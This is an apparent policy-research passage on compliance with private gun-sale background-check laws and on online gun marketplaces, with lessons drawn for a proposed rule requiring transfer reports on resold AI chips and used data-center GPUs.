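States may also differ because private sales make up more of the market in some than in others, or because their police enforce the law differently. Castillo-Carniglia and his co-authors suggest comparing how many people each state charges with breaking the law. Having more teams do this work would also help. *Synthetic Control Methodology for Examining Firearm Policy* reviewed 17 studies that used the method and found that one academic had co-authored seven of them.

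### What the states counted

Some states publish separate counts of checks on private sales, and these counts are more direct evidence than a change in the total number of checks. The Colorado and Oregon figures below include private sales at gun shows, which both states regulated before their wider laws.

| State | Law in force | Estimated change in all checks | Private sales as a share of checks |
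|---|---|---|---|
| Delaware | July 2013 | Up 22 to 34% | No figure |
| Colorado | July 2013 | No overall change | About 4% in the first year |
| Washington | December 2014 | Up 4% for handguns, within the range of chance | 1.3% in the first year, 4.8% in 2018 |
| Oregon | August 2015 | Up 18% for handguns | 2.8% in 2024 |

Before Colorado's law passed, the legislature's analysts forecast about 420,000 extra checks in two years. According to the Associated Press' *Colorado Gun Law Relies On Flawed Estimate*, they relied on the old claim that 40 percent of gun sales are private. In the first year, the Colorado Bureau of Investigation ran about 13,600 checks on private sales, 7 percent of the forecast for that year. The bureau had permission to hire for the expected surge but left about 14 posts empty.

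Some of those 13,600 checks would have been required even without the new law. Colorado had required checks on private sales at gun shows for years, and federal law already covered sales across state lines. The Associated Press (2014) reported that only 3,838 of the 6,198 private-sale checks between July and December 2013 took place away from gun shows. Another Associated Press report found little change in private-sale checks after the law took effect, although nobody knew whether total gun sales had risen or fallen over that period.

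The bad forecast explains most of the shortfall, but probably not all of it. If 13 percent of purchases in Colorado had previously gone unchecked, as in the national survey, full compliance would have produced about 44,000 private-sale checks a year, more than three times the number the state recorded. The comparison is crude because private sales may be rarer in Colorado than elsewhere.

In Washington, compliance seems to have grown slowly. The FBI recorded more than 6,000 private-sale checks in the law's first 14 months, according to Northwest News Network (2016). The Alliance for Gun Responsibility, the group behind the law, had counted a total of nearly 27,000 by October 2017. If both figures are right, the monthly pace more than doubled after the first 14 months. But even 4.8 percent of all checks is too little to show up clearly in a state's total, so the total could look flat despite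 a modest gain.

Oregon State Police counted 7,332 private-party checks in 2024, or 2.8 percent of the total. If the share was similar in the state law's first years, private-party checks account for only about a sixth of the 18 percent rise.

The law could have produced some of the rest indirectly. An owner who must visit a dealer anyway may decide to sell the gun to the dealer, and when the dealer resells it, the state counts that as an ordinary dealer sale. A buyer who faces a check either way may prefer a new gun from the shop. But handgun sales in Oregon may have risen for an unrelated reason that did not affect the comparison states. The same doubt applies to Delaware, where the increase is about as large as full compliance would produce. It would be surprising if nearly every private seller there had obeyed the law when so few did in Colorado.

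### Nevada's missing background check

In November 2016, Nevada voters narrowly approved Question 1, a ballot measure that made it a crime to sell a gun privately without a background check. The state did not enforce it for the next three years because nobody would run the checks.

Since 1998, Nevada's Department of Public Safety has run the checks for the state's gun dealers. It searches the FBI's system and state records, such as outstanding warrants, that the FBI may not have. Question 1 instead required dealers who handled a private sale to contact the FBI directly. In The Nevada Independent's *The legal fight behind Nevada's stalled universal gun background check initiative*, Don Turner, who led the National Rifle Association's state association, said the measure's backers chose this approach to avoid a cost to the state budget, which he put at $3 million to $6 million a year.

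The FBI refused in a letter of December 2016, writing that Nevada's law "cannot dictate how federal resources are applied", as quoted in the Nevada Attorney General's Office's *Opinion No. 2019-08* (2020). Two weeks later Adam Laxalt, then attorney general, advised that the state could not punish people for failing to do something impossible, and that Nevadans were excused from complying unless the FBI changed its position. Supporters sued, arguing that voters had in effect changed Nevada's arrangement with the FBI. In August 2018 a state court ruled that the measure was "unenforceable as written", according to the Nevada Attorney General's Office's *Attorney General Laxalt Issues Statement Following Court Decision Dismissing Background Check Lawsuit* (2018).

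Legislators could not correct the mistake right away, because Nevada's constitution bars them from amending a successful ballot measure for three years. In February 2019 they passed a replacement, to take effect after that period. Since 2 January 2020, a private seller has had to go through a licensed dealer, who contacts the state's own department for the background check.

The delay produced useful evidence on why people skip checks. In December 2017, while Question 1 was on hold, Nevada began offering voluntary checks on private sales and waived its usual $25 fee, but few people used them. According to The Nevada Independent's *Still largely untested, Nevada's new red flag law and expanded background checks* (2020), the department ran 194 private-party checks in 2018 and 221 in 2019, compared with about 100,000 a year for dealers. In the first 25 days after checks became mandatory, it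 ran 151, about ten times the earlier daily rate.

So a legal duty had a much larger effect than a free service. But 151 checks in 25 days is only about 2,200 a year, roughly 2 percent of the number for dealers. That is similar to Oregon's share nine years after its law, and lower than Washington's in 2018. The first weeks may not represent later years, since many sellers had probably not yet heard of the change.

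### Sheriffs, and two prosecutions

Fifty-five of Colorado's 62 sheriffs joined a federal lawsuit against the state's 2013 gun laws. John Cooke, the sheriff of Weld County, refused to enforce them, and others said enforcement would be "a very low priority", according to HPPR's *Colorado Sheriffs Refuse to Enforce New Gun Control Laws* (2013). A report reprinted by Governing predicted that the laws might be nearly irrelevant in much of rural Colorado.

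Some of the sheriffs' objections concerned the package's separate ban on magazines of more than 15 rounds. Cooke would hold up two magazines that looked the same and ask an audience how a deputy could tell which was legal. Private sales pose a similar difficulty, because a deputy who sees one man hand another a rifle in a car park cannot tell whether they went to a dealer first.

In Nevada, several sheriffs said they would not enforce Question 1, largely because the attorney general had already excused people from obeying it. The 2019 law removed that reason, but sheriffs across the state still objected to the new gun laws, and several county commissions passed "Second Amendment Sanctuary" resolutions saying they would disregard laws they considered unconstitutional.

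Most of Washington's 39 sheriffs opposed that state's measure before the vote and called it unenforceable, according to NRA-ILA's *Washington* (2014). Their opposition does not show that they refused to enforce it afterwards. Sheriffs in a dozen Washington counties did later refuse to enforce a gun law, but it was a separate law on semi-automatic rifles, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Washington sheriffs refuse to enforce new gun law approved by voters*.

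Prosecutions for unchecked sales in Washington were nevertheless rare. After a year, there were no reports of any (Northwest News Network, *One Year Later, No Reports Of Prosecutions Under Wash. Background Check Law*, 2015). *Gun Theft At Cabela's Triggers Second Prosecution Under Background Check Law* (Jenkins, 2017) counted two in nearly three years. A first offence carries up to a year in jail and a $5,000 fine, and a second is a felony.

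Both prosecutions arose from other crimes. In October 2016, Island County prosecutors charged Mark Mercado with selling David Nunez a .22-calibre pistol without a check. They believed it was used the night after the sale to kill a 17-year-old, according to the Associated Press. Nunez was 19, too young to buy a handgun from a dealer. In the second case, Terry Lee Hadley Jr. allegedly stole a rifle from a shop and passed it to a drug dealer. The prosecutor's office told Jenkins that Hadley had admitted the transfer, which made the offence "very easy to prove".

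Police would have had little reason to look into either transfer without a killing or a theft to investigate, so the two prosecutions are almost no evidence of how many people broke the law. Northwest News Network noted in 2016 that nobody knew how many private sales had happened without a check.

### States that keep a record of the buyer

Some states also collect a record of who bought the gun, which is closer to a transfer report. California requires private sales to go through dealers, who report the buyer and the gun to the state. Maryland requires private handgun sales to go through a dealer or the State Police. Michigan has long required that police receive a record of pistol sales, including those between private individuals. Michigan's system is the most relevant to a notification rule because ordinary people may have to send in the form themselves.

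There seems to be no published estimate of the share of private sales in these states for which sellers or buyers file records. State totals don't help much because they combine dealers' own sales with private ones. California received 1,028,235 applications for gun transfers in 2021 and Maryland 109,139, according to Davis, Karberg and colleagues (2025), in *Background Checks for Firearm Transfers, 2021*. Even a separate count of private filings wouldn't show what share of private sales was filed, since nobody counts the sales that people don't report.

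The nearest substitute for a direct measure of unreported sales is the 2018 survey in which 17 percent of California buyers reported no background check, though some may have been checked without noticing. California dealers run the check and file the report in the same transaction, so a private sale that skips one very probably skips the other.

Police could produce a better estimate from the guns they recover. They could set aside guns reported stolen, then compare the person who had each remaining gun with the last holder in the state's file. Recovered guns are more likely than others to have passed through criminals' hands, so the result would exaggerate how often ordinary owners fail to report transfers, but it would at least give an upper limit.

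### Why private sellers skip the check

Ignorance of the law is probably part of the explanation. Surveys have found that many gun owners are unsure whether their state requires checks on private sales. The slow rise in Washington's private-sale checks fits this, because people learn about a law over time, and Castillo-Carniglia and his co-authors suggest that private sellers were gradually adapting. A fixed cost or a long drive would not become less of an obstacle over the same period.

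Officials can also be unsure what a new law covers. Nevada's Department of Public Safety asked the attorney general whether the state's new law applied to buyers with a permit to carry a concealed gun, because dealers commonly accepted such a permit instead of a background check. In March 2020, nearly three months after the law took effect, the Nevada Attorney General's Office answered that it did.

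Cost seems to matter less than one might expect, since only 200 or so people a year sought checks when the $25 fee was waived. But the waiver covered only the state's fee. Under the Nevada Department of Public Safety's *Notice Regarding Voluntary Background Checks for Private Party Firearms Transfers* (2017), people still had to find a dealer to request the check, and the dealer could charge for his time. Washington's measure exempted private gun sales from sales tax if the parties complied with the check, according to the Washington Office of Financial Management (2014), but that exemption is worth little to people who would never have declared the sale.

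Oregon's county figures allow a rough test of whether distance to a dealer deters people from getting checks on private sales. In remote Wheeler County, dealers requested only three checks of any kind in 2024, and none was for a private sale. Anyone there who wanted to comply almost certainly had to drive to another county. But private sales made up nearly 10 percent of checks in Lake County, which is also remote, and only 1.4 percent in Clackamas County, on the edge of Portland. Distance must deter some people, but it doesn't explain the pattern across the state. The figures are sorted by where the sale took place rather than where the parties lived, so some people may have driven a long way to get a check.

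Some owners object on principle. *2-year-old Washington background check law sees first prosecution* (2016) described open non-compliance in some instances and uncertainty about what the law covered. At a gun show in Carson City, people told The Nevada Independent that the new laws intruded on their rights. Interviews like these show that the objection is sincere, but not how many objectors sell guns without a check, because an owner may object and still have a dealer run one.

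The low risk of being caught is better documented, but it shows only that sellers had an opportunity to break the law, not that this was why they did. Private-sale checks in Nevada rose tenfold in January 2020, when sheriffs were publicly criticising the law. If people obeyed only because they feared prosecution, there should have been almost no checks that month. Some people evidently comply because the law requires it, even when they are unlikely to be caught.

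The evidence doesn't allow a firm ranking of these causes, but Nevada shows that making checks free has little effect when they remain optional. A government would probably get more private sellers to comply by telling them about the duty and making it simple than by lowering the fee.

### Whom the checks stop

NRA-ILA argued that the law did nothing to stop criminals and left honest owners with fees and paperwork. It pointed out that Mercado's prosecution was the first in almost two years, and that nobody had charged Nunez over his own later transfer of the gun. Brian Sandoval, Nevada's Republican governor, had made a similar argument when he vetoed a universal background check bill in 2013.

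Two people who both want to avoid a check can easily do so, as critics say, but many private sales involve an honest seller who knows little about the buyer. In KUNC's *Private Gun Sales See Effect From New Background Check Law* (2013), the Colorado bill's sponsors argued that a seller may wrongly believe a buyer has no criminal record. By then, the law had blocked 72 private sales, about 2 percent of those checked.

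Later counts support the sponsors on a small scale. Colorado denied 260 of its first 13,600 private-sale checks, or 1.9 percent, although some of those denials came under the older gun-show rule. Nationally, agencies denied 1.3 percent of all applications in 2014, according to Davis and colleagues. Washington's rate was lower, with 50 denials among more than 6,000 checks. So some people barred from having guns do go through a check in a private sale, just as some try to buy from a dealer. The counts leave out anyone who decided not to try because the seller insisted on a check.

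A buyer who is denied may still find a less careful seller. Even so, The Trace (2019) described research in which people who failed a check were less likely to be arrested again for a violent or gun crime than people with similar criminal histories who had not been denied. This evidence about individuals is encouraging, but it doesn't establish that a state law reduces violence overall.

Research on whole states is mixed. The Trace also reported that California's law had no significant effect on gun homicides or suicides in its first decade, and that Indiana and Tennessee had no measurable change after passing and later repealing theirs. *Effects of comprehensive background-check policies on firearm fatalities in 4 states* points out that the laws in those studies date from the 1990s, when criminal records were much less complete. But *A synthetic control study of the effects of comprehensive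 background check policies* cites four studies across many states that associated these laws with fewer homicides, though in one the association held only for African Americans.

The research organisation RAND, which regularly reviews this literature, found moderate evidence in its 2026 ratings that extending checks to private sales reduces total homicides, according to We Are The Mighty. This is hard to reconcile with the results in Colorado and Washington, where the laws barely raised the number of checks. If the effect is real, it may come mostly from states where more people comply, or from buyers whom the law deters without a check.

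### Sales that only two people know about

The state can tell whether a private seller has complied only if someone else also records the sale. If a dealer skips a background check, an inspector can detect it by comparing the dealer's stock with his forms. If two private owners skip one, there are no forms to compare, and both have reason to keep quiet because admitting the sale may mean admitting an offence.

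A car sale leaves a second record even if the seller forgets to notify the state, because the buyer applies for the title in their own name. Gun buyers in most states get no similar benefit from a background check, because they can use the gun just as well without one.

People may contact the authorities more often when they benefit from doing so. In Oregon, anyone can ask the State Police, free of charge, whether a gun has been reported stolen. A buyer has reason to ask, because he could lose both the gun and his money if it was stolen. The police received about 22,000 such requests in 2024, three times the number of private-party background checks. The figures don't show how many came from private buyers, and asking the police is also easier than taking a gun to a dealer.

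A rule that required only the seller of a used AI server to send a notice would have the same weakness as Washington's law. If the start-up in Ohio forgot to report its sale, nothing would alert the authority. Buyers would be more likely to report if registration offered benefits such as a warranty, software updates or proof that the server was not stolen. If both parties wanted to hide the sale, these benefits would not help, and the second record would have to come from someone outside the deal, such as the manufacturer or the data centre that houses the server.

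## What undercover purchases, advert counts and court cases show about online marketplaces

A website that advertises private sales could supply the second record that most such sales lack, because it may still hold the advert, the messages between buyer and seller, or a record of the payment. But the site also helps barred buyers find sellers who won't check them.

How much a site's operator knows about a sale depends on the type of site. According to the City of New York's *Point, Click, Fire* (2011), auction sites generally process the sale and presumably keep some record of it. Classified sites publish an advert with contact details, and the buyer and seller finish the deal by phone and in person. Armslist, a large US classified site for guns, works this way, so its operator knows that someone offered a pistol but not whether anyone bought it.

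### Three tests of online sellers

In 2011, investigators working for New York City spent 18 days testing 125 private sellers in 14 states who had advertised on ten websites. An investigator asked each seller about the gun, confirmed that the seller had no dealer's licence, agreed a price, and then said he "probably couldn't pass a background check". Federal law required the seller to stop there, but 77 of the 125, or 62 percent, agreed to go ahead. Investigators asked five of them to meet, and all five handed over a gun for cash.

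When choosing these sellers, the city favoured sites that asked users for little identification, and sellers who posted many gun adverts or offered models common in crime. The 62 percent therefore probably overstates the share of all online sellers who would have agreed.

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates federal programmes for Congress, got a very different result when its agents tried to buy guns from private sellers on public forums and classified sites. The agents used one of five pretexts, such as claiming to have a felony conviction or a dishonourable discharge from the military. GAO's *Internet Firearm Sales* (2017) reports that none of the 72 attempts produced a gun. Twenty-nine sellers said they would not ship one, and 27 refused after hearing the pretext. In five attempts, the website froze the agents' account. The other 11 sellers appeared to be swindlers,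 two of whom took the agents' money and sent nothing.

GAO's agents also tried seven times to buy guns on the dark web, a part of the internet that requires special software and hides users' identities. In these attempts, they didn't mention any legal bar to buying a gun. They received two guns: an AR-15 rifle with its serial number removed and an Uzi that the seller had advertised as fully automatic.

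In 2018, Everytown's investigators wrote to 150 private sellers on Armslist in seven states, expressed interest in a gun and asked how the sale would work, including whether it would involve a dealer or a background check. If a seller asked, they said truthfully that they could pass a check. Everytown's *Unchecked* (2021) reports that 84 percent of sellers in states with a universal background check law said the buyer would need a check, compared with 6 percent in states without such a law.

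| Test | What the buyer disclosed | What counted as a result | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| City of New York, 2011 | He probably couldn't pass a check | The seller agreed to meet and sell | 77 of 125 agreed |
| GAO, open websites | A specific legal bar, or an address in another state | The agents received a gun | 0 of 72 |
| GAO, dark web | Nothing about any legal bar | The agents received a gun | 2 of 7 |
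| Everytown, 2018 | Nothing, or that he could pass a check | The seller said a check was needed | 84% with a state law, 6% without |

### Why the results differ

Advocates on both sides cited GAO's findings as support. NRA-ILA's *You've Got Fail* (2018) treated them as proof that private sellers will not knowingly sell a gun to someone barred from having one. Everytown (2017) said the report confirmed that the internet appeals to people who cannot legally have guns.

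GAO's request was riskier for sellers than the one New York's investigators made. A private seller who ships a gun to a stranger in another state breaks the law no matter who the buyer is, and the parcel leaves evidence. The 29 sellers who refused to ship may have done so only because of those risks, so their refusals don't show whether they would have sold the same gun to a felon in person. GAO had tried something similar in 2001, when it approached two private sellers online. Both were willing to complete the sale in person, but the agents did not go through with it.

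The 27 who refused after hearing the pretext are much better evidence for NRA-ILA's view. But a buyer who announces a felony conviction sounds like an undercover agent, and GAO notes that police use this method, so some of the 27 may have been protecting themselves. New York's investigators, by contrast, made a passing remark that a seller could laugh off. One seller did so in a recorded call before selling a rifle for $650.

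New York's test also differed in counting a seller's agreement to sell as a success, whereas GAO's required the gun to arrive. By GAO's measure, New York obtained guns in all five of its attempts, though only from sellers who had already agreed. Neither sample was random, and GAO warns that its own results do not generalise.

A real buyer who knows he is barred has good reason not to say so. The New York and GAO tests therefore measure how sellers treat a buyer who incriminates himself, and such buyers must be rare. Everytown's question is closer to a normal sale. It is also the most useful of the three for a reporting rule, because it tests whether sellers plan to follow a procedure when nothing seems wrong.

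The 84 percent roughly matches what private purchasers in regulated states reported in the 2015 national survey. It fits less well with the lack of any clear rise in checks in Colorado, one of the states in Everytown's test. Sellers who advertise publicly may know the law better than those who sell to friends. They may also give a stranger the lawful answer and then behave differently, which Everytown would have missed because it recorded what sellers said and did not complete these sales. Differences between the states could explain part of the gap between 84 and 6 percent, but they are unlikely to explain most of it.

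### What adverts can be used to count

Everytown's staff also collected more than nine million posts from Armslist between 2018 and 2020. In an average year, private sellers posted 1.6 million adverts for guns, four times as many as licensed dealers did. About 1.2 million of the private adverts came from states that did not require a check.

These totals are much larger than the number of sales. Some guns never sold, and Everytown removed only exact duplicates, so a gun reposted at a lower price would be counted twice. GAO describes an FBI agent who dealt in guns without a licence between 2005 and 2008. He sold at least 51 guns and posted at least 280 adverts on one website, more than five for each known sale. Some of the adverts were repeats for guns that had not reached his price.

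If sellers on Armslist needed as many adverts per sale, 1.6 million adverts would mean about 290,000 guns a year. The 2015 survey gives a similar figure, since about 2 percent of its recent acquisitions were online purchases, which would be roughly 280,000 of the 14 million guns Americans acquired each year. The close match is partly luck, because one man's adverts are a poor guide to a whole website and some survey respondents may not have thought of a car-park sale as an online purchase. But both calculations suggest that most adverts do not lead to a separate sale.

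Adverts are better for finding sellers than for counting sales. The FBI agent's listings helped show that he was in the business of selling guns, and he received a two-year sentence. Outsiders can rarely identify such sellers systematically. Mayors Against Illegal Guns, Everytown's predecessor, pointed out that a gun website does not show how many guns one person is offering. If sellers had to open verified accounts, the site's operator could easily count each person's listings.

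In 2018 Everytown also placed its own adverts on Armslist in Florida, Georgia, Ohio and Tennessee, and checked the public records of more than 430 people who replied. About one in nine could not legally have a gun, seven times the usual denial rate for buyers who must pass a check. Earlier rounds in four other states found between one in 18 and one in 10. The comparison with denials exaggerates the difference, because people who expect to fail a check rarely apply for one, whereas replying to an advert requires no check. The results do show that barred buyers look for guns on these sites.

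ATF makes limited use of this public material. Its officials told GAO that they cannot monitor private sales arranged online as they happen, and that their internet investigations usually begin with a tip or a request from a field agent. In one 2014 case, a seller reported a buyer who wanted to avoid using a dealer and had suggested removing the serial number. The buyer, a convicted felon, was sentenced to 33 months in prison. In fiscal years 2014–2016, ATF made 204 arrests nationwide for selling guns, online or otherwise, to people barred from having them.

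### Armslist in court

Relatives of people killed with guns advertised on Armslist have sued the site over those sales. The best-known case arose from a shooting in Wisconsin in October 2012. That month, a court issued a restraining order against Radcliffe Haughton, who had assaulted his wife, Zina, and threatened to kill her. The order barred him from having a gun. He posted on Armslist that he wanted a handgun "asap", found a private seller's advert, and bought a pistol from him for $500 in a McDonald's car park. The next day he killed Zina and two other people at the spa where she worked, and then himself.

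Her daughter, Yasmeen Daniel, sued Armslist. She alleged that its design attracted people like Haughton, because buyers could filter out licensed dealers and did not need an account. Users could flag an advert as overpriced but not as illegal. She suggested that the site should have taken buyers' names and addresses, and withheld sellers' contact details until it had confirmed the buyer was eligible.

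The main obstacle to suing online marketplaces was Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996, which forbids courts to treat a website as the publisher or speaker of information that someone else provided. A site loses this protection if it helped develop the content, which courts interpret as contributing materially to what makes it illegal. The Wisconsin Supreme Court's *Daniel v. Armslist, LLC* (2019) illustrates the test with a housing site, Roommates.com. Section 230 protected the site when users wrote discriminatory remarks in an open comment box, but not when the site required them to state characteristics such as their sex and sexual orientation, which housing law forbade it to ask about.

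The Wisconsin court found Armslist's features closer to the comment box. Private sales without a background check are lawful in Wisconsin, so the court considered a filter for private sellers a "neutral tool" that people could use lawfully or unlawfully. It treated accounts and flags for illegal conduct as precautions that Section 230 permits but doesn't require. Daniel argued that the site's creators had intended to make illegal sales easier. The court said their intent was irrelevant because this part of Section 230 doesn't require good faith. It dismissed her claims against Armslist, with one justice dissenting.

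Federal courts later also ruled for Armslist, but for different reasons. In 2021 two district judges in Wisconsin refused to apply Section 230 to Armslist but dismissed the suits anyway (Goldman, 2021, *Armslist Loses Two Section 230 Rulings, But Still Defeats Both Lawsuits*). The Seventh Circuit upheld both dismissals in June 2023 under Wisconsin negligence law. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Armslist Not Liable for Hosting Gun Sale Ads* notes that the court did not decide the Section 230 question.

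The appeals court found that Armslist was not a firearms dealer, so it had no duty, as a dealer would, to check buyers or make them wait, Bloomberg Law's *Online Gun Marketplace Held Not Liable for Multiple Killings* (2023) reported. The families also had to show plausibly that the site's failings had led to the deaths. According to Justia's *Richard Webber v. Armslist, LLC* (2023), they had not shown that the victims would have lived if users had been able to flag illegal conduct. They also complained that Armslist did not police people who sold many guns, but *Consideration of Public Policy Factors in Negligence Claims* explains that they did not connect this to the gun that killed Paul Bauer, one of the two victims. The court then declined to rehear the case, according to Goldman's *Armslist Defeats Lawsuits Over Illegal Gun Sales (Without Section 230’s Help)* (2023).

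A chip law could avoid the problem the families had in the Seventh Circuit by giving marketplaces a specific duty and a penalty for breaking it. An authority would then not have to prove that a missing report caused a particular harm. Section 230 would still be an obstacle, especially for states, because it overrides inconsistent state law.

A duty to identify sellers and report completed sales looks less open to a Section 230 challenge than a duty to screen adverts, because it doesn't depend on the content of adverts. But the Wisconsin court cites a federal case in which Section 230 defeated claims based partly on a website's failure to verify phone numbers and email addresses. Congress would do better to state in the statute that Section 230 does not block such a duty on chip marketplaces than to leave the question to the courts.

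### The eBay pill-press settlement

The US government has already tried to hold eBay to a reporting law for pill presses. These machines turn powder into tablets, and drug traffickers use them to make counterfeit medicines, sometimes containing fentanyl. The Controlled Substances Act requires sellers of pill presses to verify buyers' identities, keep records and report to the Drug Enforcement Administration. The rules are meant to make the machines traceable to the end user, according to the Department of Justice's *eBay to Pay $59 Million to Settle Controlled Substances Act Allegations*. A chip notification rule has much the same aim.

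The government alleged that eBay had done none of these things since at least October 2015, while people bought thousands of high-capacity presses on its site. The Department of Justice's *Settlement Agreement*, signed in January 2024, says that most of the presses went to residential addresses. Hundreds of buyers also bought dies that stamp pills with a drug company's markings, including "M30", the mark on a brand of oxycodone.

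These details are a good argument for giving duties to marketplaces as well as sellers. Someone who sells one press may notice nothing odd about the buyer. But if the buyer gets a counterfeit die from another seller on the same site, the operator can connect the two purchases. The operator of an AI chip marketplace could similarly notice one buyer collecting small lots from twenty sellers.

The settlement is a weak legal precedent because no court decided whether the law applied to eBay, which agreed to pay $59 million but denied that it did. The government also had an easier case against eBay than the families had against Armslist. eBay helps buyers and sellers complete their sales and takes a percentage of each one, whereas the complaint against Armslist alleged only that it earned money from advertising.

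In the settlement, eBay agreed to keep pill presses off its site and to report for three years on how well its controls were working, so the settlement did not produce transfer reports either. A marketplace that faces costly duties for a product it rarely sells may well prefer to ban it. If chip marketplaces did the same, the authority would receive fewer reports, and the sales would continue elsewhere.

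### Whom the INFORM Consumers Act leaves out

US marketplaces already have to identify some of their sellers under the INFORM Consumers Act, in force since June 2023. Congress passed it in response to complaints about stolen, counterfeit and defective goods. The duty begins when a seller has made at least 200 sales of new or unused consumer products, worth at least $5,000 in total, within 12 months. According to the National Law Review, the count includes only sales for which the marketplace processes the payment.

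The marketplace then has ten days to collect the seller's bank details, tax number and contact information, and ten more to verify them, according to *Amidst Scrutiny of E-Commerce Platforms, FTC Brings First INFORM Consumers Act Case*. Under Federal Trade Commission (FTC) guidance, sellers must confirm their details every year. Once a seller's annual revenue on the site reaches $20,000, the marketplace must also show buyers the seller's name and address.

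The Act can cover small specialist sites, even those with a single outside seller, but sellers with substantial stock can fall outside it. A man who advertises 150 used rifles on Armslist and takes cash for them is not covered, because the guns are used, the site does not process the payments, and he has made fewer than 200 sales. A company that sells a hundred unused AI servers through a marketplace would also be outside the Act, although the sales might be worth millions of dollars. It would be well short of 200 sales, and the Act applies only to consumer products, which are things people normally use for personal, family or household purposes.

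The Act's thresholds suit its purpose because someone selling fake handbags needs many customers. They would be a poor model for AI chips, where one large sale can matter more than a thousand small ones. A chip rule would need a threshold based on computing power or value, or no threshold.

### What happens when a site bans the sale

eBay banned gun sales in 1999, and New York's investigators could not find a single gun there in several searches in 2011. eBay's staff removed forbidden listings and could suspend the people who posted them. Craigslist, a general classified site, also banned guns but relied on users to flag the adverts. Over 45 days the investigators found 1,792 gun adverts on it, and users had flagged only about a third.

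Craigslist also had the worst results in New York's test, where 14 of its 17 sellers failed, compared with 34 of 63 on Armslist. An unenforced ban could produce this pattern by keeping away sellers who follow rules and leaving those who don't. But the test included only 17 Craigslist sellers, so much of the difference may be due to chance.

Evidence that bans move sellers to other sites is less direct. Mayors Against Illegal Guns counted 12,000 adverts from private sellers on Armslist in December 2011 and 83,000 in August 2013. Sellers turned away by other sites may have contributed to this growth, but any rise in demand for guns would have contributed too. To measure displacement, researchers would have to follow the same sellers from site to site, or compare adverts across many sites before and after a ban.

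Moving to hidden markets has drawbacks for sellers. GAO cites ATF reports that most dark-web sites offering guns are scams and that guns cost more as the parties take greater care to hide the sale. Police can also catch sellers there. One man who sold guns through two dark-web sites used false return addresses and packed the guns to look like computer hard drives, but he sold to undercover ATF agents, and a court sentenced him to 51 months in prison.

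### Auditing a few sites, or losing sight of the trade

Supporters of duties for marketplaces can point out that the trade is concentrated, with Armslist holding about half of the gun listings on the ten sites that New York City examined. Auditing that one company could cover more private sellers than thousands of visits to car parks where sales take place. Undercover buyers could also test whether the site followed its own rules, and the city recommended that websites run such tests themselves.

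Opponents can reply that sellers have many alternatives. More than a decade before the city's investigation, the Justice Department estimated that 80 auction sites and about 4,000 other websites offered guns for sale. If one site requires identification and another doesn't, a seller who dislikes paperwork will choose the second. Private chat groups are even harder to inspect, and a US regulator would have little power over a site run from abroad.

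Both arguments are sound, but they concern different sellers. A trafficker will leave a strict site, and would probably have lied to it if he had stayed. An honest seller who has never heard of the reporting duty has much less reason to leave, especially if the site has the most buyers and the form takes five minutes. Such sellers probably account for many of the missing reports under any rule that covers private sales. A duty on marketplaces is therefore more likely to make a register more accurate than to stop deliberate diversion. It should apply to every site that lists the goods, so that careless sellers cannot avoid it by switching sites.

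### What a chip rule could ask of a marketplace

A rule for AI chips could require the marketplace to collect a chip's serial number before publishing an advert and ask the authority whether the seller is the chip's registered holder. The authority would need to answer only yes or no. A "no" could mean that the chip was stolen or that someone had failed to report an earlier sale, and either would be worth knowing before the chip was sold again. The marketplace should keep the number out of the public advert, where a fraudster could copy it.

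The marketplace would also verify the seller's identity, and the buyer's before a sale. Some gun sites in New York's report already required a name, an address and a matching credit card, so such checks are plausible even for a small website. They would add little to the cost of selling servers worth tens or hundreds of thousands of dollars.

The third requirement would be a copy of the transfer report. A site that processes payments could hold the seller's money until both parties had filed the report. This is the strongest version of the duty because the seller would have to report to be paid. It would also solve the problem of sellers who do not know the law, since the site would tell them what to file and when.

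A classified site could not do this, because it handles no money and doesn't know whether a sale took place. It could still ask for the chip's serial number and require sellers, when they take the advert down, to state what happened to the chip. Some sellers would falsely say they had kept it, but a later advert from someone else with the same number would show that they had not.

The ban on a national gun registry would be an obstacle to a federal system like this for guns, but it does not apply to chips. A marketplace could still report only the deals made through it, so these duties would not cover the deals of a broker who finds buyers by phone or through old business contacts instead of adverts.

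## What market reports show about how used data-center GPUs are resold

Where owners sell their used GPUs determines how many sales a reporting duty on marketplaces would miss. Market reports describe a trade mostly between companies, with buyers who prefer whole servers to single cards and often want dozens at once. But nobody has counted the sales, and most published prices come from firms that profit from the trade.

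### Eight ways to sell a used GPU

The lot sizes below come from scattered reports and adverts. The last column gives the records that each kind of seller ordinarily keeps.

| Channel | Usual seller | Lot size | Record of the sale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asset-disposal firm | Company clearing out a data centre | Many servers; no figures | Inventory, drive-erasure certificates, invoice |
| Broker | Company with surplus servers | No figures | Messages and invoices |
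| GPU marketplace | Cloud company or dealer | Buyers ask for hundreds to tens of thousands of GPUs | Quote, payment, delivery |
| Auction site or forum | Individual or small dealer | Often one to three cards | Advert, and payment if the site handles it |
| Bankruptcy sale | Trustee or bankrupt company | No figures | Court filing with the buyer and price |
| University surplus sale | University | No figures | Property record with the date and price |
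| Repair shop | Owner of a broken card | Single cards | The shop's own notes, if any |
| Direct sale | Cloud company or laboratory | No figures | Contract and invoice |

Asset-disposal firms collect a company's old equipment, erase the drives and resell what still has value. HOBI's *What a Retired H100 Is Actually Worth* encourages companies to sell their old H100s through such a firm to help pay for new hardware. Some resellers add a warranty, but it may cover only their own customer. IntuitionLabs' *Used AI GPU Prices 2026* (2026), a consultancy's survey of asking prices, gives the example of ServerMonkey, whose one-year warranty on most servers ends if the buyer resells the machine. Such a warranty gives the reseller a reason to record which machine it sold, but not to find out who owns it later.

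Brokers probably leave the least complete records. *The market behind AI hardware*, published by Stoa, a marketplace that competes with brokers, describes private deals as scattered across direct messages and spreadsheets, often between parties nobody has verified. Stoa has an interest in making brokers look disorganised, but nothing obliges a broker to keep fuller records than these.

Stoa records each trade from the first request for a quote to the final inspection and holds the buyer's payment until delivery, so a site like it could make payment depend on a transfer report. A rival, Compute Exchange, opened its market for used GPUs in July 2026. It told SiliconANGLE that requests ranged from hundreds to tens of thousands of GPUs (*Compute Exchange opens secondary market for used Nvidia H100 and A100 GPUs*, 2026). This range describes requests rather than completed sales, and several sellers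 might together fill one large order.

Individuals resell GPUs on eBay and hobbyist forums. IntuitionLabs found one person offering three unused H100 modules, and others selling a single A100. It could not retrieve eBay's records of completed sales, so its figures for these sales are asking prices or prices that people remembered.

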